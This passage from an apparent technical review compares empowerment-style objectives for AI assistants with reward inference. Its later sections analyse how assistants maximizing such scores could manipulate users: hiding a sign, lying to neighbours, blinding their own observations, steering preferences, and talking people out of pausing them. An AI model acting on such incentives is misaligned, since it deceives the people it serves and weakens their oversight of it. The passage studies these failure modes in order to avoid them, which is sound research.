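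The second floor compares how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with how often they would attain it by chance. Suppose there are ten possible goals, and an average interaction satisfies two of them, whether or not the person wanted them. The chance rate is then 20%. If people attain their own goal 80% of the time, goal revelation is at least

0.8 log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.8) = 1.2 bits.

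The floor drops to 0 when the success rate falls to the chance rate of 20%, but it rises again to 0.32 bits when the success rate falls to 0%, because outcomes that never match a person's goal still carry information about that goal. An operator would therefore have to watch the success rate as well as the floor. Calculating the floor already requires records of which goal each person was pursuing and whether they attained it, so the success rate may be the more useful number.

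Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using the second lower bound to monitor how much power users keep. They advise against training a system to increase it, because rewarding the system for a higher measurement makes the measurement unreliable.

### How often the scores agree

The switches and the crossed wires are extreme cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the scores in 50,000 random states, spread evenly across 1,000 environments. In every state the person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and the simulation drew the probability of each outcome at random. Each outcome was also a goal, and the person always took the action most likely to produce the outcome they wanted.

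The inequalities held in every state. On average, capacity was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 bits and the floor was 0.274 bits. Influence under actual behavior equaled goal revelation, because this person never acts at random. Individual power averaged 1.228 bits, more than twice the capacity.

Goal revelation was low compared with its maximum of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Most of the shortfall, 1.687 bits, came from the randomness of the outcomes. The other 0.138 bits came from the roughly one-third of states where the same action was best for two or more goals, so even a perfect observer of the person's behavior couldn't have told those goals apart.

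An assistant uses a score to choose between states, so how well the measures agree on the ranking of states matters more than their averages. Kendall's τ (tau) measures this agreement and is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The floor and individual power rank states identically here, because the two always rise together.

| Scores compared | Average τ | Pairs of states ranked the same way | Same best state out of 50 |
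| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity and goal revelation | 0.751 | about 88% | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and floor | 0.619 | about 81% | 41.8% |
| Capacity and floor | 0.581 | about 79% | not reported |

Two unrelated scores would pick the same best state out of 50 only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues somewhat understate the agreement when they compare it to a coin flip. The disagreements were also often minor. The state with the highest guaranteed minimum of goal revelation was, on average, at the 96th percentile for actual goal revelation, and it was in the top tenth in 88% of environments. Still, an assistant that maximized individual power would usually not choose the state with the most goal revelation, because raising individual power raises the guaranteed minimum but not necessarily the actual amount.

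The simulation's setup favors agreement in ways that real environments may not. Every outcome is a possible goal, which rules out cases like the board of useless switches. The person also knows what each action does and always picks the best one, which rules out cases like the crossed wires and the confused person at the panel. Even so, agreement weakened as the environments grew. The τ between capacity and goal revelation fell from 0.863 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.700 with twelve actions and eight outcomes. The simulation also used ζ = 1 instead of the 2 that Heitzig and Potham recommend, so it doesn't show how well their preferred version of individual power would agree with the other scores.

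### The modeled person and the real one

Because individual power depends on a behavior model, the floor applies to the person in the model. If the model assumes that someone knows every button on the four-button panel, but the real person presses at random, the assistant calculates a floor of 2 bits when the person's actual goal revelation is 0. The theorem holds for any policy as long as every quantity refers to the same one, so its guarantee for a real person depends on how accurate the behavior model is.

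The numbers also depend on the list of goals, and the proofs assume that the person, the assistant and the observer can all see the full state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that capacity, goal revelation or individual power is a safe objective by itself. They suggest improving the behavior model as the assistant interacts with the person and bounding the model's error, so that the guarantee would also hold for the real person.

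## The rationality assumptions that return

An assistant that infers goals can go badly wrong when its model of the person is wrong. Goal-agnostic assistance was appealing largely because it seemed to avoid this problem. Individual power doesn't avoid it, because the score is calculated from a behavior model. A designer can compute capacity from the environment alone and estimate effective empowerment by watching what people do, but the existing reasons to think that raising either score will help somebody still depend on how people act.

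### The competent user behind capacity

The proof that a fully rational person's individual power is at least as large as the capacity shows what kind of user capacity suits. For each outcome, Heitzig and Potham take the best chance that any action gives of producing it, and let Z be the sum of these best chances. A fully rational person always takes the best action for their goal, so with ζ = 1 their individual power is log₂ Z. Dividing the best chances by Z gives a probability distribution *q* over the outcomes. No action can beat an outcome's best chance, so for every action *a*

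Σ_s′ P(s′ | a) log₂ [P(s′ | a) / q(s′)] ≤ log₂ Z.

The left side is the divergence of the action's results from *q*. Mutual information never exceeds the average divergence from any fixed distribution, so no way of choosing actions can convey more than log₂ Z bits.

The bound fails once the person makes mistakes. On the four-button panel, capacity is 2 bits for everyone, but with ζ = 1, individual power falls from 2 bits for a person who always presses the right button to 1.80 bits at β = 3, 0.93 bits at β = 1 and 0 bits for someone who presses at random. Heitzig and Potham conclude that capacity corresponds, in a sense, to fully rational actors.

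When the exponent ζ is 2, as Heitzig and Potham recommend, even a perfectly rational person's individual power can be lower than the channel capacity. On the panel with the broken circuit, capacity is 0 bits and individual power is −2 bits. For exponents above 1, they therefore compare individual power with a modified capacity that subtracts ζ − 1 times the randomness of the outcomes. In this example, the modified capacity is also −2 bits.

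Unlike a Boltzmann model, capacity makes no prediction about behavior, so observing a person can't show that a capacity figure is wrong. The rationality assumption enters when a designer treats capacity as a measure of what a particular person can accomplish. That is reasonable only if the person knows what each action does and can carry it out. "Competent" might describe such a person better than "rational", because capacity doesn't require them to have consistent goals, or any goals.

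### A theorem linking influence to reward

For effective empowerment, Myers and colleagues offer a more explicit reason to expect a benefit. They ask when raising it helps people who act to maximize a reward, and answer with what they believe is the first formal link between the two. Let J be the average total reward that people obtain, on a scale from 0 to 1, where the average covers people with different reward functions. Let E be effective empowerment in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Their Theorem 3.1 states that for any β above 0 and a sufficiently long horizon,

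√E ≤ (β/e) J, or equivalently J ≥ (e/β) √E,

where e is about 2.718. If E is 0.5 nats, the theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.96 at β = 2 but only 0.19 at β = 10. So the guarantee gets weaker as people become more reliable.

The proof has four steps, and each brings in an assumption about the person or the world:

1. The person is Boltzmann-rational. They also respond to the assistant's actual policy, because the action values in the Boltzmann formula already include what the assistant will do next.
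2. The discount factor γ approaches 1, so the "later state" in the definition of effective empowerment moves into the distant future. Myers and colleagues argue that this state then no longer depends on the current action, except that the action reveals something about the person's reward function R, which shapes their long-run behavior. Influence therefore can't exceed I(R; A), the information that actions carry about the reward.
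3. A Boltzmann-rational person choosing among *k* actions with values between 0 and 1 has an entropy of at least log *k* − (β/e)². Since *k* actions have at most log *k* nats of entropy to begin with, I(R; A) is at most (β/e)².
4. The rewards are uniformly distributed over the states and average zero, so random actions earn nothing on average. Myers and colleagues use this to sharpen the limit from (β/e)² to (βJ/e)², which gives the theorem.

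The training algorithm uses none of these assumptions. They matter only for the claim that what it maximizes is good for people.

Some of these assumptions are hard to accept for real people. Uniformly distributed rewards imply a population that cares as much about where a cushion is as about whether dinner is ready. Myers and colleagues say that other distributions would require a correction favoring states more likely to be rewarding, but an assistant could apply it only if it knew something about what people want. Assuming that people respond to the assistant's policy is also demanding, because the policy keeps changing during training. Heitzig and Potham deliberately avoid this assumption in their 2026 model, where people react to what the assistant has done so far because they can't observe its policy.

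If the distant future doesn't depend on the current action, as the second step assumes, then the person's actions have no lasting effects, and their only remaining influence is to reveal the person's goals. The theorem would then link reward to how easily those goals can be inferred from the person's actions, rather than to how much the person can change.

### Where the guarantee fails

The theorem is false as stated. Suppose someone presses one button on the four-button panel and the chosen door stays open permanently. With uniformly distributed rewards, every door is equally likely to be the favorite, so the averaged influence is 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, whatever the person's β. At β = 2, the theorem would guarantee a reward of at least 1.6, but the maximum reward is 1.

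This example meets the stated condition that every state be reachable from the start. The proof needs the stronger condition that the present state eventually stop affecting the future, which a permanently open door violates. But the guarantee also fails when the stronger condition holds. Suppose a person sets a lamp to red or blue at every step, and people's preferences between the colors are uniformly distributed. The table compares the guarantee with the reward that a person with β = 2 would get.

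| Discount factor | Approximate look-ahead | Guaranteed reward | Actual reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.10 | 0.002 |

The longer horizon makes the mismatch worse. Total reward can't exceed 1, so with a look-ahead of 100 steps, the color at any one step is worth at most about 0.01. Even with the strongest possible preference, a person with β = 2 then picks their preferred color only 50.5% of the time. Both the influence and the reward shrink toward zero as γ approaches 1, so the inequality holds in the limit as 0 ≤ 0, but this doesn't show that it holds at any actual horizon.

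The error is in step 4, which multiplies (β/e)² by J². Because J is at most 1, this tightens the limit, and step 3 doesn't justify that. On the four-button panel with β = 1, each press reveals 0.118 nats about the goal. This is within the original limit of 0.135 nats but well above the tightened limit of 0.031 nats, which uses the 48% success rate as J.

Even a valid version of the theorem might not have covered the experiments, because Myers and colleagues used γ = 0.9 and don't say how large γ would have to be for the theorem to apply.

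The original limit in the third step survives. If a Boltzmann-rational person's choice reveals a lot about their goal, β must be fairly high, so the person must be fairly reliable. But this inference depends heavily on the Boltzmann formula. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that revealing a goal doesn't by itself guarantee success, so any repaired theorem would still need an assumption that rules out consistent mistakes.

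### One record, several explanations

It would help if an assistant could learn the behavior model from data instead of assuming it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why watching people is not enough. They model a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. They ask what an algorithm could learn about the two parts if it already knew the person's entire policy, meaning what they would do in every possible state.

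An assistant that assumed nothing about how a person plans could learn almost nothing about their reward from their behavior. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The simplest proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. Whatever the assistant does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function consistent with everything it knows. Observing the person in more environments may not help, because a planner can also produce their behavior there.

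A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. Three absurd explanations come out close to the shortest possible:

- The person wants nothing and simply acts this way.
- The person wants exactly what they do at every moment, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do at every moment, and fails every time.

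For a sensible explanation of a person's behavior, there is also another explanation of about the same length in which the person has the opposite goals and pursues them as badly as possible.

A sensible explanation is probably much longer than the absurd ones because it has to describe human bias in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people would pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number. A full planner would have to specify the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the sensible explanation is much longer, and they label this claim a conjecture. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, so they have to restrict the result to "reasonable" languages.

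Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree, which means that they share assumptions about what counts as a plausible goal and an ordinary mistake. An algorithm also needs some of these "normative assumptions," as the paper calls them, and it can't get them from observation alone. Asking the person doesn't solve the problem, because an answer is also an action, and the algorithm has to assume something about how answers relate to goals.

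The four-button panel shows how the result affects goal-agnostic measures. Suppose the records show that someone always presses button 2. The table gives three explanations that fit these records equally well, with individual power calculated at ζ = 2.

| Explanation | Effective empowerment | Individual power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wants door 2 and knows the panel | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Wants door 3 but mixes up buttons 2 and 3 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
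| Presses button 2 out of habit, whatever they want | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Effective empowerment is the same in every row because it depends only on what the person does. In familiar situations, recorded actions are enough to calculate it. This is an advantage over reward inference because the assistant doesn't have to decide which explanation is right.

It loses some of this advantage when it changes the situation. If it repaints the faded labels, the person in the second row will probably switch to button 3, while the other two will carry on as before. The old records don't show how each person will respond. An assistant that learns by trial and error, as in the experiments by Myers and colleagues, can repaint the labels and see what happens. An assistant that must decide in advance, because the change is costly or hard to undo, needs a theory of why the person presses button 2.

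Individual power depends on how the assistant explains the person's behavior, even in familiar situations. To calculate it, the assistant must know what this person would do if they wanted door 1 or door 4. That depends on the person's planner, which can't be determined from behavior alone, so the assistant still needs assumptions about the planner even if it leaves the actual goal unknown.

### Which errors carry over

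Researchers studying reward inference have examined what happens when the behavior model is wrong. Only some of their findings apply to goal-agnostic measures.

A wrong value of β can matter more for individual power than for reward inference. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a model robust to an error if an algorithm with unlimited data still learns a reward function that ranks policies correctly. Under their definition, reward inference is robust to a wrong but constant β, because doubling every reward has the same effect on a Boltzmann-rational person as doubling β. An algorithm that assumes β = 5 when the true value is 3 will infer rewards three-fifths of their true size and still rank every policy correctly. Individual power has no adjustable scale, since attaining a goal always counts as 1, so the same mistake leads an assistant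 to offer 147 menu options instead of 19.

Goal-agnostic measures fare better than reward inference when errors in the predicted actions are small. Skalse and Abate (2024) concluded that very mild errors in the behavior model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, suppose a nearly indifferent person presses the button for their favorite door 26% of the time and each of the others slightly less than 25% of the time. A slight habit that shifts two percentage points to another button would make a different door seem to be the favorite.

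Hong and colleagues agree that small, specially constructed biases can cause arbitrarily large errors, but they identify conditions under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, and support this with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that one of these conditions is opaque and may not hold in typical cases. They also object to measuring the error by the ordinary distance between two reward functions, because two functions with very small rewards can be close by that measure and still rank every policy in opposite orders. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a large error. If an assistant will act on the inferred reward, the ranking is what matters, so Skalse and Abate have the better measure for this purpose.

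Goal-agnostic scores don't have this instability. Shifting two percentage points between buttons barely changes the mutual information. Individual power is calculated from probabilities of success, which also change gradually. If a model misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each decision, its predicted chance of reaching a goal after ten decisions is off by at most 10 percentage points. This bound requires no special condition on the data, but it grows with the number of decisions and is useless by a hundred. It also requires knowing how accurate the model is for goals the person has never pursued, and there may be nothing to check that against.

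People's systematic errors cause almost the same problem for calculating individual power as for inferring rewards. In simulations, Chan and colleagues found that using the wrong model of a person did far more damage than irrationality that the algorithm accounted for. One of their simulated people looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away to notice. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality would infer that the nearby reward must be almost as good. An assistant that calculated individual power from the same model would predict that the person could easily reach the distant reward if they wanted it, and would calculate no benefit from putting up a sign pointing to it.

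The effects of errors about the person's patience or beliefs are more mixed. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the standard behavior models are not robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how actions change the world. This happens because different reward functions can produce identical behavior. For example, adding a bonus for entering a room and a matching penalty for leaving it may not change what the person does. Whether the two cancel depends on the discount factor, so an algorithm that uses the wrong one can infer a reward function that favors the wrong policies.

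This failure doesn't affect a measure that infers no rewards. But individual power still requires a correct account of what people believe their actions will do, as in the example of the door with the six-digit code. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that reward inference can fail catastrophically when the algorithm is wrong about which options the person was choosing between. A capacity calculation makes a similar error when it counts a code the person doesn't know.

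Better models of people would help with both approaches. *More Than Irrational* (2025) adds a general model of limited memory to a line of research that explains apparent irrationality as sensible reasoning with limited resources. Such a model could predict that someone will forget which button opens door 3, which would give an assistant using individual power a reason to label the buttons. Armstrong and Mindermann say that this line of research could in theory explain many biases and supply starting assumptions about how people plan, but that doing so in practice seems extremely difficult.

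Horter and colleagues propose a more limited fix for language model training. They vary β instead of keeping it constant, so that the algorithm gives less weight to judgments likely to reflect a cognitive bias. Somebody still has to decide which judgments are biased, and that decision is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### What each measure needs to know

The table compares reward inference with the three measures of influence. An "assumption" is what must be true for a higher score, or a more confident inference, to be good for the person.

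| Approach | What the designer must know about the person | Assumption | What goes wrong if it is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward inference | What they did, and how likely that was under each possible goal | The behavior model is right, and the list includes their goal | The assistant becomes confident in the wrong goal and acts on it |
| Channel capacity | Which actions they can physically take | They know what each action does and can carry it out | The assistant adds options that they can't find or use |
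| Effective empowerment | How they act in the situations to be scored | Varied actions reflect varied goals, not confusion | The assistant favors confusion and neglects a decisive person |
| Individual power | How they would act under every listed goal, including goals they don't hold | The behavior model is right for all of these goals, and the list is fair | The assistant credits them with abilities they lack and leaves obstacles in place |

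Heitzig and Potham would reply that a goal-agnostic assistant still needs less than this comparison suggests, because it never has to identify one person's goal. They expect a designer could compile the list of possible goals mostly from statistics about people in general, without collecting data on each individual.

This reply is right for many improvements. Suppose the person who always presses button 2 had a panel with a broken circuit that opened doors at random. Repairing the circuit raises their individual power from −2 bits to 2, 1 or 0 bits, depending on which of the three explanations is true. Their power rises in every case, so the assistant can safely make the repair without knowing why they press button 2. An assistant that inferred the goal and opened door 2 itself would help only if the first explanation was correct.

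The reply is weaker when the assistant has to choose between improvements. Suppose it has time either to repaint the labels or to add a fifth button that opens a fifth door, also on the list of goals. For a person who knows the panel, new labels add nothing and the fifth button adds 0.32 bits. For a person who mixes up buttons 2 and 3, new labels add 1 bit and the fifth button adds 0.58 bits. For the person who presses button 2 out of habit, neither adds anything. To choose well, the assistant has to know what kind of mistakes this person makes, and reward inference requires the same information.

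In one respect, individual power requires more than goal inference, because the assistant has to predict more of the person's behavior. A goal-inferring assistant only has to know how likely the observed actions were under each goal to update its beliefs. An assistant that calculates individual power has to predict whole courses of action for every goal on the list, in situations that may never have occurred. Once a goal-inferring assistant starts to act, it also has to predict how the person will respond to its help. But it can concentrate on the few goals that still seem likely, while an assistant that maximizes individual power has to keep predicting behavior for all of them.

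## Incentives to change how the person behaves

An assistant that works beside someone for months changes how they act, deliberately or not. The comparisons so far have treated the person's behavior only as something the assistant has to know or predict. Whether the assistant gains from changing that behavior depends on which measure it maximizes.

### Two ways to raise effective empowerment

Take a single button press. Let θ be anything the assistant can adjust, such as the wiring of the panel or the lighting above it. The person's pressing frequencies π(a) and the results of each press P(s′ | a) may both depend on θ. Effective empowerment is Σ_a π(a) D(a), where D(a) is the divergence from the capacity calculation, which measures how much the results of an action stand out from the overall mix p(s′). Its derivative is

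dI/dθ = Σ_a (dπ(a)/dθ) D(a) + Σ_a π(a) Σ_s′ (dP(s′ | a)/dθ) log₂ [P(s′ | a) / p(s′)].

The other pieces of the derivative vanish because probabilities sum to 1. The sum with dπ/dθ is the behavior term, and the sum with dP/dθ is the channel term. Repairing a broken circuit affects the score through the channel term. The behavior term is the gain from getting the person to act differently on the same panel. For someone who presses button 1 nine times in ten and button 2 once, D is 0.15 bits for button 1 and 3.32 bits for button 2. If the assistant gets them to move one press in a hundred from button 1 to button 2, the score rises by about 0.03 bits.

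Exact channel capacity doesn't depend on how often the person actually takes each action, so changing those frequencies can't change it. It is calculated using the frequencies that maximize it, which may shift when the assistant rewires the panel. But at the maximum, every action in use has the same D(a), so a small shift among those actions adds nothing to the capacity.

The split is less clear over several steps, because effective empowerment then counts the person's later actions as part of how the world responds. A change in those actions therefore also affects the channel term.

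Capacity does, however, depend on what the person is able to do, so teaching them to swim raises it and injuring them lowers it. The line between ability and behavior depends in turn on what the designer counts as an action. Clearer labels, like requests for confirmation, raise capacity only if the designer defines the action as the order the person meant to give.

Using an estimate of capacity can also make the objective depend on the person's behavior again. Suppose the assistant learns what each button does only by watching the person, who has used only buttons 1 and 2, so it estimates the capacity at 1 bit. Coaxing the person into trying button 3 raises the estimate to 1.58 bits, while the true capacity stays at 2 bits.

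The argument also covers only the score in one situation. An assistant scored on total capacity over time does better when the person stays in situations with many options, so it has a reason to influence the choices that lead there. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that chooses to have a child and then has far fewer places to go on vacation. An assistant aiming to keep their options open might try to talk them out of having the child.

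### Taking down the sign

Suppose a sign beside the four-button panel shows which button opens which door. Someone who wants door 2 every day reads the sign and always presses button 2, so their effective empowerment is 0 bits. If the assistant removes the sign, the person has to guess because the buttons look alike. Their effective empowerment rises to 2 bits, the most this panel allows, while their chance of opening door 2 falls from 100% to 25%. The wiring has not changed, so the whole gain comes from the change in behavior.

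This example illustrates what the formula favors and is not an experimental result. It also assumes that the assistant scores the person for one known goal. If the calculation averages over four equally likely goals, the score is 2 bits with or without the sign, so the assistant has no reason to take the sign down or put it back.

A real person would also relearn the panel. Someone who remembers which buttons they have tried finds door 2 after 2.5 presses on average, and their score then returns to 0. Removing the sign once would therefore raise the score only briefly. To keep the score up, the assistant would have to rewire the buttons each time the person worked them out.

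An assistant could even raise the score without affecting the person, by knowing less about them. Myers and colleagues assume that the person and the assistant observe the same state, and warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations could exploit this assumption. Suppose someone announces each morning which door they want. The score is 0 if the assistant records the announcement, because it can then predict every press, but rises to 2 bits if the assistant stops recording it.

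### What each measure favors

The table compares four changes that don't alter the panel's wiring. Individual power uses ζ = 2 and an accurate behavior model. Effective empowerment is calculated for one known goal, except after the change in the last row, where the state doesn't record which door the person wants that day.

| What the assistant does | Channel capacity | Effective empowerment | Individual power |
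| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes down the sign | 2 → 2 bits | 0 → 2 bits | 2 → −2 bits |
| Explains the panel to someone who mixes up buttons 2 and 3 | 2 → 2 bits | 0 → 0 bits | 1 → 2 bits |
| Lets a tired person rest (β rises from 1 to 3) | 2 → 2 bits | 1.83 → 0.76 bits | −0.15 → 1.60 bits |
| Persuades someone who always wants door 2 to want a random door each day | 2 → 2 bits | 0 → 2 bits | 2 → 2 bits |

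Effective empowerment rewards the assistant for making the person's actions more varied, whether the variety comes from confusion, fatigue or changing tastes, while individual power rewards it for helping the person make better decisions. When β varies with the state, as Heitzig and Potham allow, an assistant that maximizes individual power has a reason to turn on a light, wait until morning or suggest a break before an important decision.

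Most people would welcome that sort of help, but the score rewards any increase in β, however the assistant achieves it. If someone chooses more reliably when a talkative friend is away, the assistant has a reason to keep the friend away. It also has a reason to move the person into states where its model overestimates how reliably they choose, even though the person gains nothing from the move.

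Individual power can also rise when people hold false beliefs about each other. Heitzig and Potham expect this to happen when accurate expectations lead people to outcomes that are bad for everyone. Suppose two neighbors share a well, and each wants a full tank by evening. If both pump gently, each succeeds 80% of the time. If both pump hard, the well runs low and each succeeds 60% of the time. If only one pumps hard, that neighbor succeeds 90% of the time and the other 30%. Each does better by pumping hard whatever the other does, so both pump hard. If the assistant falsely tells each neighbor that the other will cut off the electricity to anyone who pumps hard, both pump gently, and each one's individual power rises by 0.83 bits.

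The assistant could get the same result honestly by truthfully announcing that it would cut the power itself, but the score gives it no reason to prefer honesty. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe about others' behavior and what the assistant's model predicts. That would discourage the lie about the neighbor, but not lies about the well. It would also treat the assistant's model as correct, so an assistant that was wrong about the neighbors would have an incentive to spread its mistake. Heitzig and Potham add that it isn't clear whether such manipulation is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases people's total power.

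Their analysis of the pause button suggests a similar incentive, though they don't state it. Because the person loses the assistant's help by pausing it, an assistant that can persuade people has a reason to talk them out of pausing, even if it leaves the button working.

A goal-agnostic assistant gains nothing by changing which goal on its list the person holds, because individual power counts every goal equally. This is no longer true under the compromise in which the assistant learns which goals are likely. Suppose door 1 always opens, door 2 opens half the time, and the person is equally likely to want either. With ζ = 2, the sum weighted by the probability of each goal is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, which gives a score of −0.68 bits. Repairing door 2 or persuading the person to want only door 1 would each raise the score to 0 bits, so the assistant would do whichever was easier. With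 the original unweighted sum, the repair adds 0.68 bits and the persuasion adds nothing.

### Influence as a way to earn reward

The problem of AI systems changing the standard by which they earn reward predates its application to empowerment. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extended the usual model of sequential decisions so that the AI's actions can change a person's reward function. In one example, a recommender system can show conspiracy content to a user, Bob. He hates it at first, so the first exposure earns −100, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure earns +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that moment, influencing him increases its total reward as soon as it plans three steps ahead.

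Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change. Effective empowerment has the same structure because it scores each step using the person's behavior at that step. In the sign example, the average score is 0 bits per press before the change and 2 after it, so the same comparison favors taking the sign down if the person never relearns.

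A shorter horizon is only a partial defense. It rules out influence that takes many steps or raises the score only after a long delay. But it can also hide the long-term harms of influence, as with clickbait, which gets a click now and lowers the user's trust later. Even an assistant with a short horizon could gain from taking down the sign, because that raises the score at the next press.

Some of the danger doesn't apply to measures of influence. A system that depends on people's approval can gain from flattery, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that flattering or deceptive answers from language models can be understood this way. Flattery can raise a score based on mutual information or on success at listed goals only if it changes what the person does.

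Their evidence consists of theorems and toy examples, so it shows that the incentive exists but not how strongly a trained assistant would act on it. The Overcooked experiments with effective empowerment can't show this either, because the simulated cook imitated recorded play. The assistant could change the cook's situation but couldn't teach, mislead or wear down a person over time.

### Telling teaching from manipulation

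Changing Bob's preferences with conspiracy content seems plainly wrong, but the same numbers can also describe piano lessons that a child dislikes at first and later enjoys. Carroll and colleagues argue from such reinterpretations that we sometimes can't identify the right objective from the formal structure alone.

The same applies to measures of influence. Each one is calculated from some combination of what actions do, how the person acts and which goals are on the list, but not from how the person came to act that way. Suppose someone believes that button 2 opens door 3 and button 3 opens door 2. The assistant could explain the mistake. It could also say that an electrician swapped those two wires this morning, which is false but leads the person to the right buttons. Either statement raises individual power from 1 bit to 2.

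A longer horizon might reveal some difference, for instance if the person later expects the electrician to swap the wires back. But it would penalize the lie only as a risk to later success, so it would not penalize a lie that never caused a mistake. People who object to being deceived even when it helps them would need to add honesty as a separate requirement.

A score can still separate good effects from bad ones, as individual power does with the explanation and the missing sign.

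Even individual power may not reward teaching when the assistant can do the task itself. If the assistant opens the right door on request every time, the person can attain all four goals and scores 2 bits, whether or not they understand the panel. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the assistant plan as though it might someday break down and start acting at random, or even against the person. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it stops working before the next request. A person who mixes up buttons 2 and 3 then attains two of the goals with certainty and the other two 90% of the time, for a score of 1.86 bits. Explaining the panel would now add 0.14 bits, which gives the assistant a modest reason to teach.

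### An interface that adapts along with its user

The behavior term can also benefit the person. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) designed an interface that learns what a user's commands mean without knowing the task or asking for feedback. The user gives a command x, such as a hand gesture or a mouse position, and the interface turns it into an action that moves the world from state *s* to state *s*′. The interface starts random, the user adapts to it, and an algorithm then adjusts it to raise a mutual information score.

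An obvious score is I(x; s′ | s), the influence of the command on the next state. But as with the crossed wires, it can't distinguish an ordinary keyboard from one with its keys randomly rearranged. Reddy and colleagues' solution assumes that people give noisier commands through a confusing interface. They add I(s; x), which measures how closely the user's commands follow the situation, and obtain

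I(s; x) + I(x; s′ | s) = H(x) − H(x | s, s′).

The entropy H(x) is meant to exclude a degenerate solution in which an interface makes commands perfectly predictable by frustrating users until they always give the same one.

The panel example shows a weakness in the formula. Suppose the person wants one of the four doors, chosen at random each time, a lamp shows which one, and the interface can detect the lamp's signal.

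| | I(s; x), situation to command | I(x; s′ given s), command to result | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the sign, always the right button | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Without the sign, random presses | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The sign raises the added term and lowers the original term by exactly the same amount, because the noisiness of the commands, H(x | s), is added in one term and subtracted in the other. When each command has its own visible result, H(x | s, s′) is 0, and the sum depends only on the variety of the commands. A rearranged keyboard on which someone types at random then scores at least as well as an ordinary one. The sum does penalize an interface that ignores commands or makes several of them do the same thing.

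The score nevertheless did fairly well in tests. Reddy and colleagues computed it for 540,000 time steps of earlier data, in which people typed with their eyes, controlled simulated robot arms and played Lunar Lander. Its average rank correlation with task success was 0.43, and in each of the five domains the interface with the highest score also had the best results.

In one set of Lunar Lander data, however, the correlation was at first strongly negative. The software prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced the player's influence over the next moment but kept them in the game. Measuring influence on the end of the episode instead made the correlation positive. Reddy and colleagues could see that this setting was better because they knew the true results. A designer who didn't know the task would have to guess the right time scale, which the researchers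 call the main limit on the method's generality.

Twelve people used a mouse whose movements the interface rotated by some angle. They tried five random rotations and an interface that the algorithm adjusted after every ten attempts. In under 30 minutes, the algorithm usually settled on no rotation or a rotation of 180 degrees, which people found easy to reverse in their heads. Participants then moved in straighter lines and reached the targets sooner than with the random rotations. They agreed more strongly that the system improved over time when the algorithm adjusted it (5.83 out of 7, against 3.33 for the random rotations). Their ratings for feeling in control did not differ significantly (4.92 against 4.08).

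This is evidence that people and an assistant can adapt to each other while a mutual information score rises and performance improves. But the assistant could only change an angle, so it couldn't do harmful things like hide the target or distract the user. The study also compared the assistant with random rotations, which doesn't show whether the added term helped. Users with awkward rotations sometimes got stuck at the edge of the screen, where many commands have no visible effect, and the original term alone would penalize that.

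Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prefer to measure whether people attain their goals, because that detects a rearranged keyboard without assuming that confused people act more randomly. However, this requires a list of goals and a model of the person's behavior, which Reddy and colleagues did not need.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to calculate the score with a behavior model that the designer fixes in advance and the assistant can't affect. This sets the behavior term to zero. With effective empowerment, the assistant then has no reason to take down the sign, because the model keeps predicting that the person will press button 2.

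An assistant scored with a fixed model of the person also gets no credit for teaching. If the model includes the person's confusion about buttons 2 and 3, explaining the panel does not change the score. As practice made the person more reliable, the model would become outdated, and the assistant would keep offering menus that were too short for them.

For individual power, holding the behavior model fixed can make the assistant's incentives worse. An accurate model predicts that the person will guess once the sign is gone, so removing the sign lowers the person's measured power by 4 bits. A model that ignores the sign predicts no loss. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 version avoids this problem because its behavior model responds to the assistant's past actions. The assistant therefore still gets credit for teaching and a penalty for confusing people, but it also still has incentives to manipulate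 beliefs.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) take a more selective approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, delicate if it is hard to say what it should be like and deliberate interference could easily harm it. They score each action only by the effects that don't pass through the delicate part. To do this, the designer picks a default action and calculates the reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under that default.

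In their toy example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person stands on the shortest path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets a reward of 10. When the person's position is marked as delicate, the robot plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. It therefore gains nothing from pushing and takes the long way around for a reward of 1. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path.

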